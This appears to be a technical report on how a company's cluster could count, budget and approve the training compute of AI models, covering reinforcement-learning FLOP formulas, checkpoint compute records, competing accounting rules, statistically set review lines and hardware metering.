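A reinforcement learning step takes 2·P·G + 6·P·K FLOPs, where P is the number of parameters, G is the number of tokens the model processes while generating, and K is the number it trains on. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) calculates this sum for each step and adds up the steps. If the model trains on everything it generates, the compute is 8·P per token. Some programs also run a frozen reference model to stop the trained model from drifting too far. This adds another forward pass, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10·P. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) covers a whole run in one formula, with 6·P for each pretraining token and 8·P for each reinforcement learning token.

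Suppose the user in the example follows the 10 trillion tokens of pretraining with reinforcement learning. At each step the model writes 16 answers to each of 1,024 problems, with an average of 8,000 tokens per answer, or 131 million tokens in all. At 8·P per token, one step takes

8 × 70×10^9 × 131×10^6 = 7.3×10^19 FLOP

Pretraining has used 4.2×10^24 FLOP, excluding attention. That leaves 0.8×10^24 FLOP, or about 10,900 steps, before the run reaches the 5×10^24 threshold. If the scores level off after 8,000 more steps, the run ends at 4.8×10^24 FLOP and needs no approval, but if they take 12,000, it ends at 5.1×10^24 and needs approval.

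| Version of the example | FLOP per step | Steps until the run reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on every answer | 7.3×10^19 | 10,900 |
| Also runs a reference model | 9.2×10^19 | 8,700 |
| Discards half the answers before training | 4.6×10^19 | 17,400 |
| Trains on every answer, but the check ignores generation | 5.5×10^19 (too low) | 14,500 (too high) |

Published research runs are usually far smaller. One run in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) took 50 steps, each with 128 problems, eight answers per problem and about 4,200 tokens per answer. At 8·P FLOP per token, the reinforcement learning used 1.2×10^19 FLOP for a model of about 7 billion parameters, less than a single step in the example.

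Ignoring generation can cause a much larger error than the table suggests. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter agent, generation took 89% of the operations. The program dropped any group of answers that all earned the same score, since the model can't learn from them. The figures imply that the model processed about 24 tokens during generation for each token it trained on. Counting only training would have captured about a ninth of the total. The imbalance was greater in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search behind each move took 5.4×10^13 FLOP, about 540 times the 10^11 FLOP used to train on that move.

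The service therefore needs both the number of tokens generated and the number used for training, and neither is fixed when the job is submitted. If the model learns to reason longer and its answers grow from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, every step uses twice as much compute.

In a 2025 article co-written with people from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. It also estimated that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which ran for about 8,000 steps, used a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

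GPU-hours can grow faster than operations in reinforcement learning. Reflection AI used four to five GPUs to generate text for every GPU that trained on it, although generation takes a third as many operations per token as training. If it trained on everything it generated, each generating GPU did roughly a twelfth to a fifteenth as many operations as each training GPU. A cap on GPU-hours will therefore flag many reinforcement learning jobs that are well below the FLOP threshold.

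### Approving a budget instead of a forecast

Approvers don't need to know when a run will end if they approve an amount of compute. Every run could start with an automatic budget equal to the threshold, 5×10^24 FLOP, and need approval to exceed it. The approvers would then set a larger budget, and the user would need their approval again to go beyond that.

The example cluster can perform 3.5×10^23 FLOP a day at its peak rate. At 40% utilization it performs 1.4×10^23 a day, so the automatic budget lasts about 36 days, compared with 29 days at 50%. An open-ended run can start without anyone guessing its length, and approval only needs to be considered when the budget runs low.

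However, the scheduler enforces a limit on hours, not FLOP. If it grants all 36 days at once and utilization rises to 50%, the run will exceed its compute budget by a quarter. Granting only 14 days, which is how long the budget would last at the peak rate, prevents this but leaves most of the budget unused. If the cluster can measure the compute used so far, the scheduler can grant time in instalments, each equal to the remaining budget divided by the peak rate.

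| Instalment | Days granted | Days in total | Budget used at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 40% |
| 2 | 8.6 | 22.9 | 64% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 28.0 | 78% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 31.1 | 87% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 32.9 | 92% |

If the run uses 16-bit arithmetic, it can't exceed its budget during any instalment, even if utilization jumps to 100%. After five instalments it has used 92% of the budget, provided the measurements are right.

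Users should ask for an extension before the budget runs out. In the example, a request at 80% of the budget gives approvers about a week to respond. Approvers should judge the new total rather than the size of the extension, because ten successive 10% extensions would multiply the budget by 2.6. Budgets should be large enough that approvers don't see a request every few days.

### Why a check on each job isn't enough

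Training runs commonly span many jobs, as Apertus 1.5 did. Xu and colleagues list 130 Slurm jobs for the extra pretraining of the 70-billion-parameter model, each on 2,048 GPUs with the same nominal 16-bit peak as the H100. The average job lasted 6.7 hours and used about 13,700 GPU-hours, around 1% of the cap of 1.4 million GPU-hours. Together the jobs used 1.78 million GPU-hours. Applying the cap to each job separately would have allowed all 130 to start, even though their total exceeded it.

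The original Apertus run was split across a chain of jobs for legitimate reasons. Failures ended some jobs, and for about two weeks another project needed the whole supercomputer by day, so training continued at night and on weekends. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) explains how the run passed from one job to the next. Slurm sent each job a warning shortly before its time limit, the program saved a checkpoint and stopped, and the next job resumed from that checkpoint. A Slurm setting ensured that only one job in the chain ran at a time. An insider could use the same standard features to divide a large run into small jobs.

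Estimating each job's compute from its configuration also misses the model's total compute. All 130 jobs together come to about 9×10^23 FLOP by 6·P·D, less than a fifth of the illustrative threshold. Training the resulting model took about 7.7×10^24 FLOP in total, because the jobs started from a checkpoint that had already taken 6.74×10^24 FLOP to train.

Slurm's group limit adds up GPU-minutes across many jobs, but by account rather than by model. Two accounts could take turns training from the same checkpoint and each stay below its limit. A team might also reach its limit through dozens of unrelated experiments. Totaling compute by model avoids both problems.

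### A running total on each checkpoint

Each checkpoint can carry a record of all the compute that went into it. When a job asks to resume from a checkpoint, it may start if

S + E ≤ B

S is the checkpoint's total, E is the estimate for the new job, and B is the run's budget. The earlier example of a job that resumes after 8 trillion tokens fails this test because S, including attention compute, is already 3.6×10^24, and the 4 trillion tokens still planned would take the sum past the automatic budget. If the service uses the ceiling for E instead, it can still let the job run on 4,096 H100s for four days without approval.

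Long runs save checkpoints often, so the total can stay close to the true figure. Coles and colleagues saved one every 250 steps. In the example, 250 steps take about 18 minutes and use about 1.8×10^21 FLOP, or 0.04% of the threshold.

A single compute total per checkpoint is enough when each checkpoint continues from only one earlier checkpoint, but not when developers combine models. Suppose a base model has used 3.0×10^24 FLOP, two teams each train a copy of it using another 0.5×10^24 FLOP, and someone then averages the parameters of the two results. Adding the two models' totals gives 7.0×10^24 FLOP, which counts the base twice. The correct total is 4.0×10^24 FLOP. Each checkpoint's record therefore has to list the stretches of training that produced it, so that the service can count each stretch once.

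These records are only useful if the user can't change them. A cluster service should write them, because a training program that wrote its own could set its total to zero. The service can identify each checkpoint by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so renaming the file doesn't separate it from its history.

However, any change to a checkpoint's contents changes its hash, and developers change checkpoints routinely. Xu and colleagues reduced theirs from 1.2 terabytes to 132 gigabytes by deleting data that only the training program needs. Approved conversion tools therefore have to copy the record to the new file. The service should send any job that uses an unrecorded checkpoint to the approvers. It also has to identify which checkpoint a job loads, probably most reliably by giving the job access only to the one named in its request, because a program with access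 to the whole file system can load another.

Models from outside the company need a starting compute total. Zero is reasonable for a model that anyone can download, because the approval rule is meant to control what insiders do with the company's compute. The record should still include the model's origin.

Once a model's total compute has passed the threshold, every later job that trains it starts above the threshold, even a ten-minute one. Approvers can avoid reviewing each of these jobs by including an allowance for fine-tuning in the original approval. For a model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, a 2% allowance is 10^23 FLOP, less than a day on the example cluster at 40% utilization. All jobs that start from the model should share one allowance, or a user could get a new one for every copy.

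### Four sets of rules for what belongs in the total

A running total covers the training behind a model's parameters, but developers also spend compute on synthetic data (text that models generate for training), failed experiments and other models. Four published sets of rules differ on how much of this to include: the Commission's guidelines; the study by Erben and colleagues; the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies; and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025). All four concern regulation rather than approval within a company.

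| Use of compute | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Include, unless the data are public | Include only if the data depend on the current state of the model in training | No rule | Include |
| Discarded branches | Exclude if people only learned from them | Exclude | Exclude | Include |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Exclude | Exclude | No rule | Include |
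| Merged models | Include the compute behind all the merged parameters | Include the shared base once, plus the separate training | Include all parts if the developer then trains them together | Include, except for existing open models |
| Fine-tuning | Include if the original developer does it | Include | No explicit rule | Include, unless it only reduces risks to society |

**Synthetic data.** The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including samples that the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the ten. Public synthetic data are exempt because developers may be unable to tell them from other public data. Erben and colleagues exclude any synthetic data that could also be used to train other models. They don't want to treat a company that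 generates its own data differently from one that buys data, and they doubt that an auditor could trace where the text came from. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model, and calls this an extreme case.

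Erben and colleagues and the Forum leave out discarded branches because they don't contribute directly to the final parameters. Casper and colleagues want to include them, along with recomputation, because developers could otherwise hide much of a project from regulators. The approval check happens at submission, when nobody knows whether the user will discard a branch, so the scheduler should treat each branch as a possible final model, count its compute from the beginning of the run, and check that total against the threshold. It needs to add branches together only if someone merges them.

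In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, and it can gain a lot from very little compute. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which was partly distilled from R1 but whose widely quoted cost of $6 million leaves out R1's training. Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's forward passes if it supplies probabilities for the student to match, but not its training, because they see no way to work out how much of the student's ability came from it.

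Inside one company, leaving the teacher's training compute out of the student's total is less dangerous than it is for a regulator. The teacher had to pass the same approval check when the company trained it, so the company already knows its compute. But an insider could distill an approved model into an unapproved one of similar ability, and a compute threshold would probably miss this.

When models are merged, both the Commission and Erben and colleagues add up the compute used to train each one. They disagree about models built from existing parts, such as a mixture of experts made from ten models that were each trained with 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's rule gives at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest part, 10^25 FLOP, because they expect the combined model to draw mainly on abilities its parts already have. They acknowledge that developers could exploit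 this rule to hide compute. An approval rule should use the sum, because otherwise an insider could train several parts below the threshold and join them.

**Fine-tuning.** The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of pretraining as part of the same model's lifecycle. A different company that modifies the model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. That allowance would be far too generous inside a company, because it would permit another 1.7×10^24 FLOP on a model already at the threshold. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, to avoid discouraging it, but they would require a justification that auditors can check. The scheduler can't determine whether a job only reduces risks, and an insider could call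 any job safety training.

The rules also differ on how precisely small amounts of compute must be counted. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. At the illustrative threshold of 5×10^24 FLOP, 20% is 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the 0.8×10^24 FLOP gap between the example's 4.2×10^24 FLOP and the threshold.

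Much of the disagreement arises because the groups want to use the count for different purposes. The Commission, like Erben and colleagues, wants a practical indicator of a model's capabilities. The Forum wants a consistent measure that doesn't burden developers with work that adds little information. Casper and colleagues mainly want to prevent developers from gaming the count.

### One project under the four rules

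The choice of rule can decide whether a project needs approval. Suppose the example project includes the following work:

| Activity | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the final 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens | 4.2×10^24 |
| Generating 6 trillion tokens of private text with another 70-billion-parameter model, and keeping 1 trillion of them for training | 0.84×10^24 |
| Training a branch on 1 trillion tokens, then discarding it | 0.42×10^24 |
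| Training the model that generated the text | 3.0×10^24 |

Erben and colleagues' rules give 4.2×10^24 FLOP. They exclude the compute used to generate text because that text could be used to train other models. The Forum's brief probably gives the same figure, though it doesn't mention synthetic data. Both figures are below the threshold. The Commission's rules add the compute used to generate the text, for a total of 5.04×10^24 FLOP, just above the threshold. Casper and colleagues' principles include everything, for a total of 8.5×10^24 FLOP.

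### What the scheduler can see

The scheduler can't apply most of these rules by itself. It records who submitted each job, how many accelerators the job held and for how long. If the cluster also keeps checkpoint records, the scheduler can look up which model a job started from and how much compute went into that model. This is enough to enforce a compute budget on the training that produced a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning if the records also cover the jobs that generate the text it trains on.

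The scheduler can't detect how text is used after an inference job ends. The same job might serve customers, test a model or generate training data, and the user might not decide which until later. The scheduler also can't detect whether a dataset is public, whether a team has really abandoned a branch, or whether an outside company's model generated some of the data.

Approvers need a project record to answer these questions. Casper and colleagues propose an itemized report that describes each activity, its purpose, the compute it used, and the reason for any estimate or exemption. Inside a company, each entry could also list job IDs, so approvers can compare the claimed compute with the scheduler's logs. They could then spot large inference jobs that don't appear in any project's record.

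Work outside the main training run can account for most of a project's compute. Apertus 1.5 had an allocation of about 9 million GPU-hours, but the logged pretraining jobs for its two models used only about 2 million. Later training stages, evaluation and experiments account for at least part of the difference. Checkpoint records would show which of the jobs outside pretraining trained the final models, but the project's own record would be needed to determine what the others were for.

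## How far below the threshold should the review line sit?

Any estimate made before training may turn out too low. Suppose a developer sends a job to the approvers only when its estimate reaches the approval threshold. If overestimates and underestimates are equally common, half of the runs that end exactly at the threshold will start without approval. To catch more of these runs, the developer can send jobs to the approvers at a lower estimate, called the review line. How far below the threshold this line should sit depends on the size of the errors, and therefore on how settled the plan is when someone makes the estimate.

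### When the total becomes known

Erben and colleagues list six points in a model's development at which the developer knows more and more about the total.

| Point | Timing relative to training | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before | Rough model size, most compute available |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Model design, amount of data, preliminary plan |
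| Scaling experiments (small trial runs) | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested design and settings |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved hardware |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of compute |
| End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Final total |

They choose the point when the developer commits resources as the time to notify a regulator. By then the developer has a high-confidence estimate but hasn't yet spent most of the compute. A month or two earlier, the estimate would be much less certain. After training starts, notification would come late for prevention.

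The timings are approximate. Erben and colleagues say in their summary that developers typically know enough one to three weeks before pretraining, but they also recommend notification three to four weeks before. Companies keep their development processes private, so they inferred the stages partly by reasoning that nobody spends this much money without planning. They rank the stages by certainty but give no error estimate for any of them.

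A user normally submits a training job when resources are committed or just after, so the scheduler gets about the best estimate available before training. The developer can also ask for documentation that Erben and colleagues expect to exist by then, such as the utilization found in scaling experiments, the assumed rate of hardware failures, and the shortest and longest planned durations. The longest planned duration is especially useful. If the user in the example expects 10 trillion tokens but might continue to 12 trillion, the longer run comes to 5.04×10^24 FLOP by 6·P·D, and the job should go to the approvers for that reason alone.

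A developer that trains a model continuously doesn't commit to all of the training at once. Erben and colleagues suggest that it give notice when it commits to a training plan that it expects will cross the threshold within a set period.

### What the law asks for before training

The EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities (presumed above 10^25 FLOP), or after "it becomes known that it will be met". This wording comes from the Commission's *Article 52*, a consolidated text of the law as of 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dated 8 July 2026, amended other parts of the Act, but the consolidated text shows no change to this duty.

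There is more pressure to change the 10^25 figure. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. Erben and colleagues had recommended 10^26.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that providers should estimate their cumulative training compute before the main training run starts, because they allocate compute in advance. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits, and describe the method. If the estimate falls short, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

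The estimate has to be accurate to within 30% of the reported value, in the provider's best judgement, and the provider should document its assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

The guidelines' procedure compares the estimate with the threshold itself, without a review line. A model that ends at exactly 10^25 FLOP could therefore have an acceptable estimate as low as 10^25 / 1.3, or 7.7×10^24, and its provider might not notify until monitoring revealed the excess. That is tolerable for a notification rule, because the regulator still learns about the model from a late notice, but an approval rule is meant to get consent before the company uses the compute. With the illustrative threshold of 5×10^24 FLOP, the same 30% margin would put the review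 line at 3.8×10^24, so the example job, at 4.2×10^24, would go to the approvers.

California's SB 53, as signed, defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a model for which that person "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. A company that intends to exceed 10^26 can therefore fall under the law on the first day of training. The law doesn't prescribe an estimation method or a margin of error, and it doesn't require notice before training. A dated estimate in the company's files would still be useful evidence of what it intended.

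### How closely do two estimates of the same run agree?

The 30% margin is a requirement that nobody derived from measured errors. Erben and colleagues came closest to measuring these errors when they compared Epoch AI's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and combine them with the geometric mean, the square root of their product. When two estimates are a factor of 1.4 apart, the geometric mean is a factor of √1.4, or 1.18, from each. They describe this as reducing the difference to about 20%. But the mean of any two numbers lies between them, whether or not the true total does, so the 20% says nothing about accuracy. (The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which makes little difference here.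 It is 1.17 times the lower estimate, and the geometric mean is 1.18 times.)

Both means have a serious drawback for an approval rule, because one false input pulls the result down. Suppose the user in the example declares 3 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. The configuration estimate falls to 1.3×10^24 FLOP, while the hardware estimate at 40% utilization stays at 4.2×10^24. The geometric mean is 2.3×10^24 and the harmonic mean 1.9×10^24, both less than half the threshold. The check should use the higher of the two estimates, which still sends the job to the approvers.

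The comparison gives a rough idea of how large the errors might be. They are easiest to handle on a logarithmic scale, where an estimate of half the true total is as far off as an estimate of double. If the ratios between the two methods' estimates are lognormally distributed (their logarithms follow a bell curve), a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.68 imply that the natural logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.46. If the two methods' errors are independent and typically the same size, each method's error has a standard deviation of 0.46/√2, or about 0.33, on the same logarithmic scale.

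A value of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable starting point. At that value, about two thirds of estimates are within a factor of 1.35 of the true total, and 95% are within a factor of 1.8.

The sample can't show that estimates made before training are this accurate. All 23 comparisons use details that developers disclosed about models they had already trained, so the token counts and running times were largely known rather than planned, as they are at submission. Extensions, restarts and code changes all add errors that these comparisons leave out. Developers who publish enough detail for both calculations may also keep better records than others.

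The two methods can also agree when both estimates are too low, as happens if a developer leaves a whole training phase out of both its token count and its GPU-hours. A sample of 23 models reveals little about rare large errors, since an error that affects 5% of models would appear in only about one of them. The reported R² of 0.897, which measures how well one estimate predicts the other, is weak reassurance because a high R² is easy to get when the models range widely in size, even if the two estimates for individual models differ by a factor of two.

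### Deriving the line

Let C be a run's true total and E the estimate at submission. Assume that

E = C · e^ε

where ε is a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The check misses a run if E falls below the review line, L. For a run whose true total equals the threshold, T, the probability of a miss is

Φ(ln(L/T) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Φ equals 5% at −1.645, so a line that misses 5% of these runs is at

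L = T · e^(−1.645σ)

With σ = 0.3, the review line L is 0.61 of the threshold, or 3.05×10^24 FLOP. The example job's estimate of 4.2×10^24 FLOP is well above that, so the job goes to the approvers. A developer who accepts only a 1% chance of a miss replaces 1.645 with 2.326, which puts the line at half the threshold.

The 5% applies only to runs that end exactly at the threshold. Larger runs are harder to miss.

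| True total (FLOP) | Missed if the line is at the threshold | Missed if the line is at 0.61 of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0×10^24 | 50% | 5% |
| 6.0×10^24 | 27% | 1.2% |
| 7.5×10^24 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1.0×10^25 | 1% | Less than 0.01% |

The share of runs missed overall depends on how common runs of each size are. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation of false alarms, that the number of jobs at or above a given size halves each time that size doubles. A review line at the threshold then misses 10% of all runs that should have had approval, and a line at 0.61 of the threshold misses about 0.6%.

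Under the same assumption, about 19% of jobs with the example's estimate of 4.2×10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold. The example job therefore probably won't need the approvers' consent, but there is a substantial chance that it will.

The formula also assumes that the estimates are right on average. They may well be too low, because a team whose model is still improving has a reason to train for longer than it planned. If estimates are typically 10% too low, the review line has to come down by another 10%, to 0.55 of the threshold.

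Occasional blunders do more damage than bias. Suppose that 5% of estimates are a further factor of three too low, for example because someone miscounted the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. The line at 0.61 then misses nearly 10% of runs at the threshold instead of 5%, and about 4% of runs at 7.5×10^24 FLOP instead of 0.1%. Catching these runs would require a much lower line, and checking the parameter count properly takes less work.

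### What a wider margin costs

As estimation errors grow, the review line has to be set lower, so more jobs that stay below the threshold get reviewed. The table shows the number of reviews for every ten runs that cross the threshold, under two assumptions about how quickly jobs become rarer as they get larger.

| Log-standard deviation | Review line (FLOP) | Share of the threshold | Reviews if doubling the size halves the number of jobs | Reviews if doubling the size leaves a quarter | Example job |
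|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.24×10^24 | 85% | 12 | 14 | Starts |
| 0.3 | 3.05×10^24 | 61% | 17 | 32 | Review |
| 0.5 | 2.2×10^24 | 44% | 26 | 85 | Review |
| 0.7 | 1.6×10^24 | 32% | 40 | 267 | Review |

Moving from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the number of reviews by half if large jobs are fairly common, and nearly triples it if they are rare. For a cluster of 20,000 H100s at 40% utilization, however, the wider margin adds less than one review a week even in the worst case. In a year, such a cluster could complete at most about 50 runs that reach the threshold, 82 that reach the 3.05×10^24 line, or 114 that reach the 2.2×10^24 line.

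At 40% utilization, the 16-bit ceiling estimate leads to 25 reviews for every ten large runs under the first assumption and about 63 under the second. The configuration estimate, with a review line based on a log-standard deviation of 0.5, leads to 26 and 85, so it creates more work than the ceiling and offers weaker protection. It saves work only if the log-standard deviation of its errors is below about 0.45, or a somewhat higher limit if the developer has to set the ceiling for 8-bit arithmetic.

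The first row assumes better estimates, with a log-standard deviation of 0.1. The example job then falls just below the review line and starts without review. An error that small might be realistic for the operation count of one training step, but it is very optimistic for a whole run, because the total also depends on the number of steps. Including attention raises the example job's estimate to 4.5×10^24 FLOP, above even this line.

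A developer should replace the 0.3 with a figure from its own records. For each finished run, it should divide the estimate first submitted, before anyone revised the plan, by the measured total and take the logarithm. The figure is the standard deviation of these logarithms. But few developers have many large runs to learn from. If ten runs give a log-standard deviation of 0.3, the true value could be as high as 0.49 at 95% confidence, which would put the line at 0.44 of the threshold instead of 0.61. Small runs would supply more data, but they may fail and change in different ways from a month-long run on thousands of GPUs.

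Errors of this size matter less to a regulator. Erben and colleagues point out that legal thresholds work on the scale of orders of magnitude, and that mistaking a run of 2×10^25 FLOP for one of 4×10^25 makes little difference. Both are above the EU's threshold. But an error of this size could mean that a run estimated at 84% of the approval threshold is actually over it.

### Guard bands

Engineers face the same problem when they test whether a product meets a specification. If a shaft may be at most 10 millimetres wide and the gauge is uncertain by a few hundredths, a shaft that reads 9.99 may still be too wide. The usual reference is JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. It distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which the inspector applies to the reading. The gap between them is called a guard band.

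In these terms, the approval threshold is the tolerance limit and the review line is the acceptance limit. A common choice in the guide is a guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty, which is usually two standard deviations. With a log-standard deviation of 0.3, that puts the line at e^(−0.6), or 0.55, of the threshold, and it would miss 2.3% of runs whose actual compute exactly equals the threshold. The line at 0.61 uses 1.645 standard deviations, so it is slightly more lenient.

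The guide also covers guard bands on the other side of the limit. For example, police may ticket only drivers measured well above the speed limit, to avoid ticketing anyone because of radar error. The choice of side depends on which mistake is worse. For an approval rule, missing a run is worse than reviewing one needlessly, so the margin belongs below the threshold. The Commission compares the estimate directly with the threshold, which matches what the guide calls simple acceptance and leaves no guard band.

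JCGM 106 also distinguishes the risk for one item from the risk across everything the inspector tests. The 19% chance that a job with the example's estimate will cross the threshold is a risk for one item. The share of large runs that go unreviewed is a risk across all items, and the developer can reduce it by lowering the review line.

The analogy is weaker for the source of the uncertainty. A laboratory can calibrate a gauge against a known length as often as it likes, and the reading doesn't depend on what result anyone wants, whereas the person estimating a job's compute may want the estimate to fall below the threshold.

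### When the submitter chooses the inputs

The miss rates above hold only if the errors are independent of what the user wants. An insider who wants to avoid review can work backwards from the review line to a token count that passes, and the probability of a miss is then close to 100% whatever σ is.

In the example, 7.2 trillion tokens give an estimate of 3.02×10^24 FLOP, just below the review line of 3.05×10^24. The plan implies a utilization of 29%, which is low but ordinary. At 50%, the job would cross the threshold within its 30 days. A developer who looked only at its record of honest runs would still believe the line misses very few jobs that cross the threshold.

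With a lower line, an insider would have to understate the job's compute by more to avoid review, and a comparison with GPU-hours might reveal the lie. The implied utilization of this request would fall below 20% only if the line were under 2.1×10^24 FLOP, or 42% of the threshold. Even then, the insider could blame slow code. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two estimates can't detect fraudulent reports, and that direct verification would need access to the hardware. A developer that runs its own cluster has that access, though a regulator usually doesn't.

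Honest users can distort the estimates too. If someone's job is estimated at 3.2×10^24 FLOP, the easiest way to avoid a delay is to cut the declared tokens by 5% and extend the run later. The developer can look for this by counting jobs on both sides of the line. A cluster of estimates just below it suggests that users are adjusting their plans to pass. Keeping every rejected or withdrawn version of a request would also help reveal users who try several token counts in a row.

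An enforced ceiling limits a job's compute rather than predicting it. If the developer sets the ceiling for the fastest usable number format, there is no error distribution to estimate and no need for a guard band.

The review line is for estimates that depend on what the user says about the model or the data. A request for 2,048 H100s for 13 days, for example, has an 8-bit ceiling of 4.6×10^24 FLOP, which is 91% of the 5×10^24 threshold and far above the review line. If that request is the whole run, the job can still start without review, because it could not exceed the threshold even if the user's statements were false.

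## How accurately can the cluster measure compute while the job runs?

Once a job is running, the cluster can measure its compute instead of forecasting it. Compute budgets and checkpoint records both need a running total of this compute. The cluster can use the training program's own report, read counters on the chips, measure power draw, or multiply the allocated time by the accelerators' peak rate. These methods are listed from the one that requires the most trust in the job to the one that requires the least.

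### The training program's own report

Most training programs log how many tokens they process per second. Multiplying that by the FLOP per token gives the job's FLOP per second. Coles and colleagues reported about 723 tokens per second per GPU for their 70-billion-parameter model, on up to 4,096 GPUs. The 6·P·D formula converts this to 3.0×10^14 FLOP/s per GPU, or 31% of the 16-bit peak. At that speed, 4,096 GPUs perform 1.07×10^23 FLOP a day and reach the illustrative threshold of 5×10^24 FLOP on day 47.

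This meter adds almost no overhead, and it counts only the operations that training requires. But the user's code writes the log, so an insider can enter any number. Even programs whose users are honest miscount operations. The cluster can avoid many of those mistakes by taking only the token count from the program and applying its own formula, although the token count would still be unverified.

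An outside inspector may not have token counts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that calculating model FLOP utilization requires them, while hardware utilization, which covers every operation the chip executes, is easier to measure from outside the program.

### Why "GPU utilization" isn't a count of operations

NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, displays a percentage called GPU utilization. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the share of time in which at least one kernel (a function running on the GPU) was executing. It doesn't depend on how much of the chip the kernel uses. An A100 has 108 multiprocessors, the blocks that do its arithmetic, and Sheinberg and colleagues note that a job using just one of them can still show 100%.

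AMD's utilization metric can be even less informative. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) trained models on an AMD MI210 with batches of 1 to 128 sequences. The chip's reported utilization was 100% throughout, while its average MFU rose from 1.2% to 44.3%.

If the cluster used this percentage as U in N·L·H·U, U would probably be close to 100% for the example job, and the metered total would be near the ceiling of 1.05×10^25 FLOP. This would be a cautious error because it overestimates the job's compute, but the percentage would add little information to a count of GPU-hours.

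Other counters are more specific. Multiprocessor activity measures how many multiprocessors have work assigned, but this includes work waiting for memory, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the manual for its data-center monitoring software. Tensor activity is a closer measure of compute. It is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, are active.

### A measure built from two counters

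In May 2026, Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA described a measure based on tensor activity, which they call Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU). They start from the approximation

tensor activity = active cycles / all cycles ≈ actual FLOP per cycle / peak FLOP per cycle

The peak rate is in FLOP per second, however, and assumes the chip runs at its maximum clock speed. Chips often run slower to limit power and heat. Each cycle can still do the same work, but fewer cycles fit into a second. Multiplying by the ratio of the clock speeds corrects for this:

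OFU = tensor activity × clock speed / maximum clock speed

If the tensor cores in the example job are active in 50% of cycles, and the clock averages 1,464 MHz, which is 80% of its 1,830 MHz maximum, OFU is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%.

When the NVIDIA team ran 16-bit matrix multiplications continuously on an H100, the chip's clock averaged 1,352 MHz, or 74% of its maximum. Estimating the compute rate from tensor activity without correcting for clock speed would have overstated it by about 35%.

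Accurate readings also require the right maximum. An H100 has 132 multiprocessors, each of which can do 4,096 16-bit FLOP per cycle on its tensor cores. At 1,830 MHz, that gives the official peak of 989×10^12 FLOP/s. Other parts of the chip can run at 1,980 MHz, and an operator who used that figure by mistake would get readings about 8% too low.

Idle time causes a subtler error, because an idle chip slows its clock and adds few cycles to the total. Suppose the tensor cores are active in every cycle for 30 seconds at 1,830 MHz, then idle for 30 seconds at 345 MHz. They are active in 84% of the cycles but only half of the time. Multiplying that 84% by the average clock speed for the whole minute gives the correct result, 50% of the compute possible in a minute at 1,830 MHz, while multiplying it by the clock speed from the busy half gives 84%.

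In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) found that raw readings of multiprocessor utilization on H100s running scientific software differed from a detailed profiler's by 28 percentage points on average. A correction based on clock speeds and busy time reduced the gap to 2.3 points.

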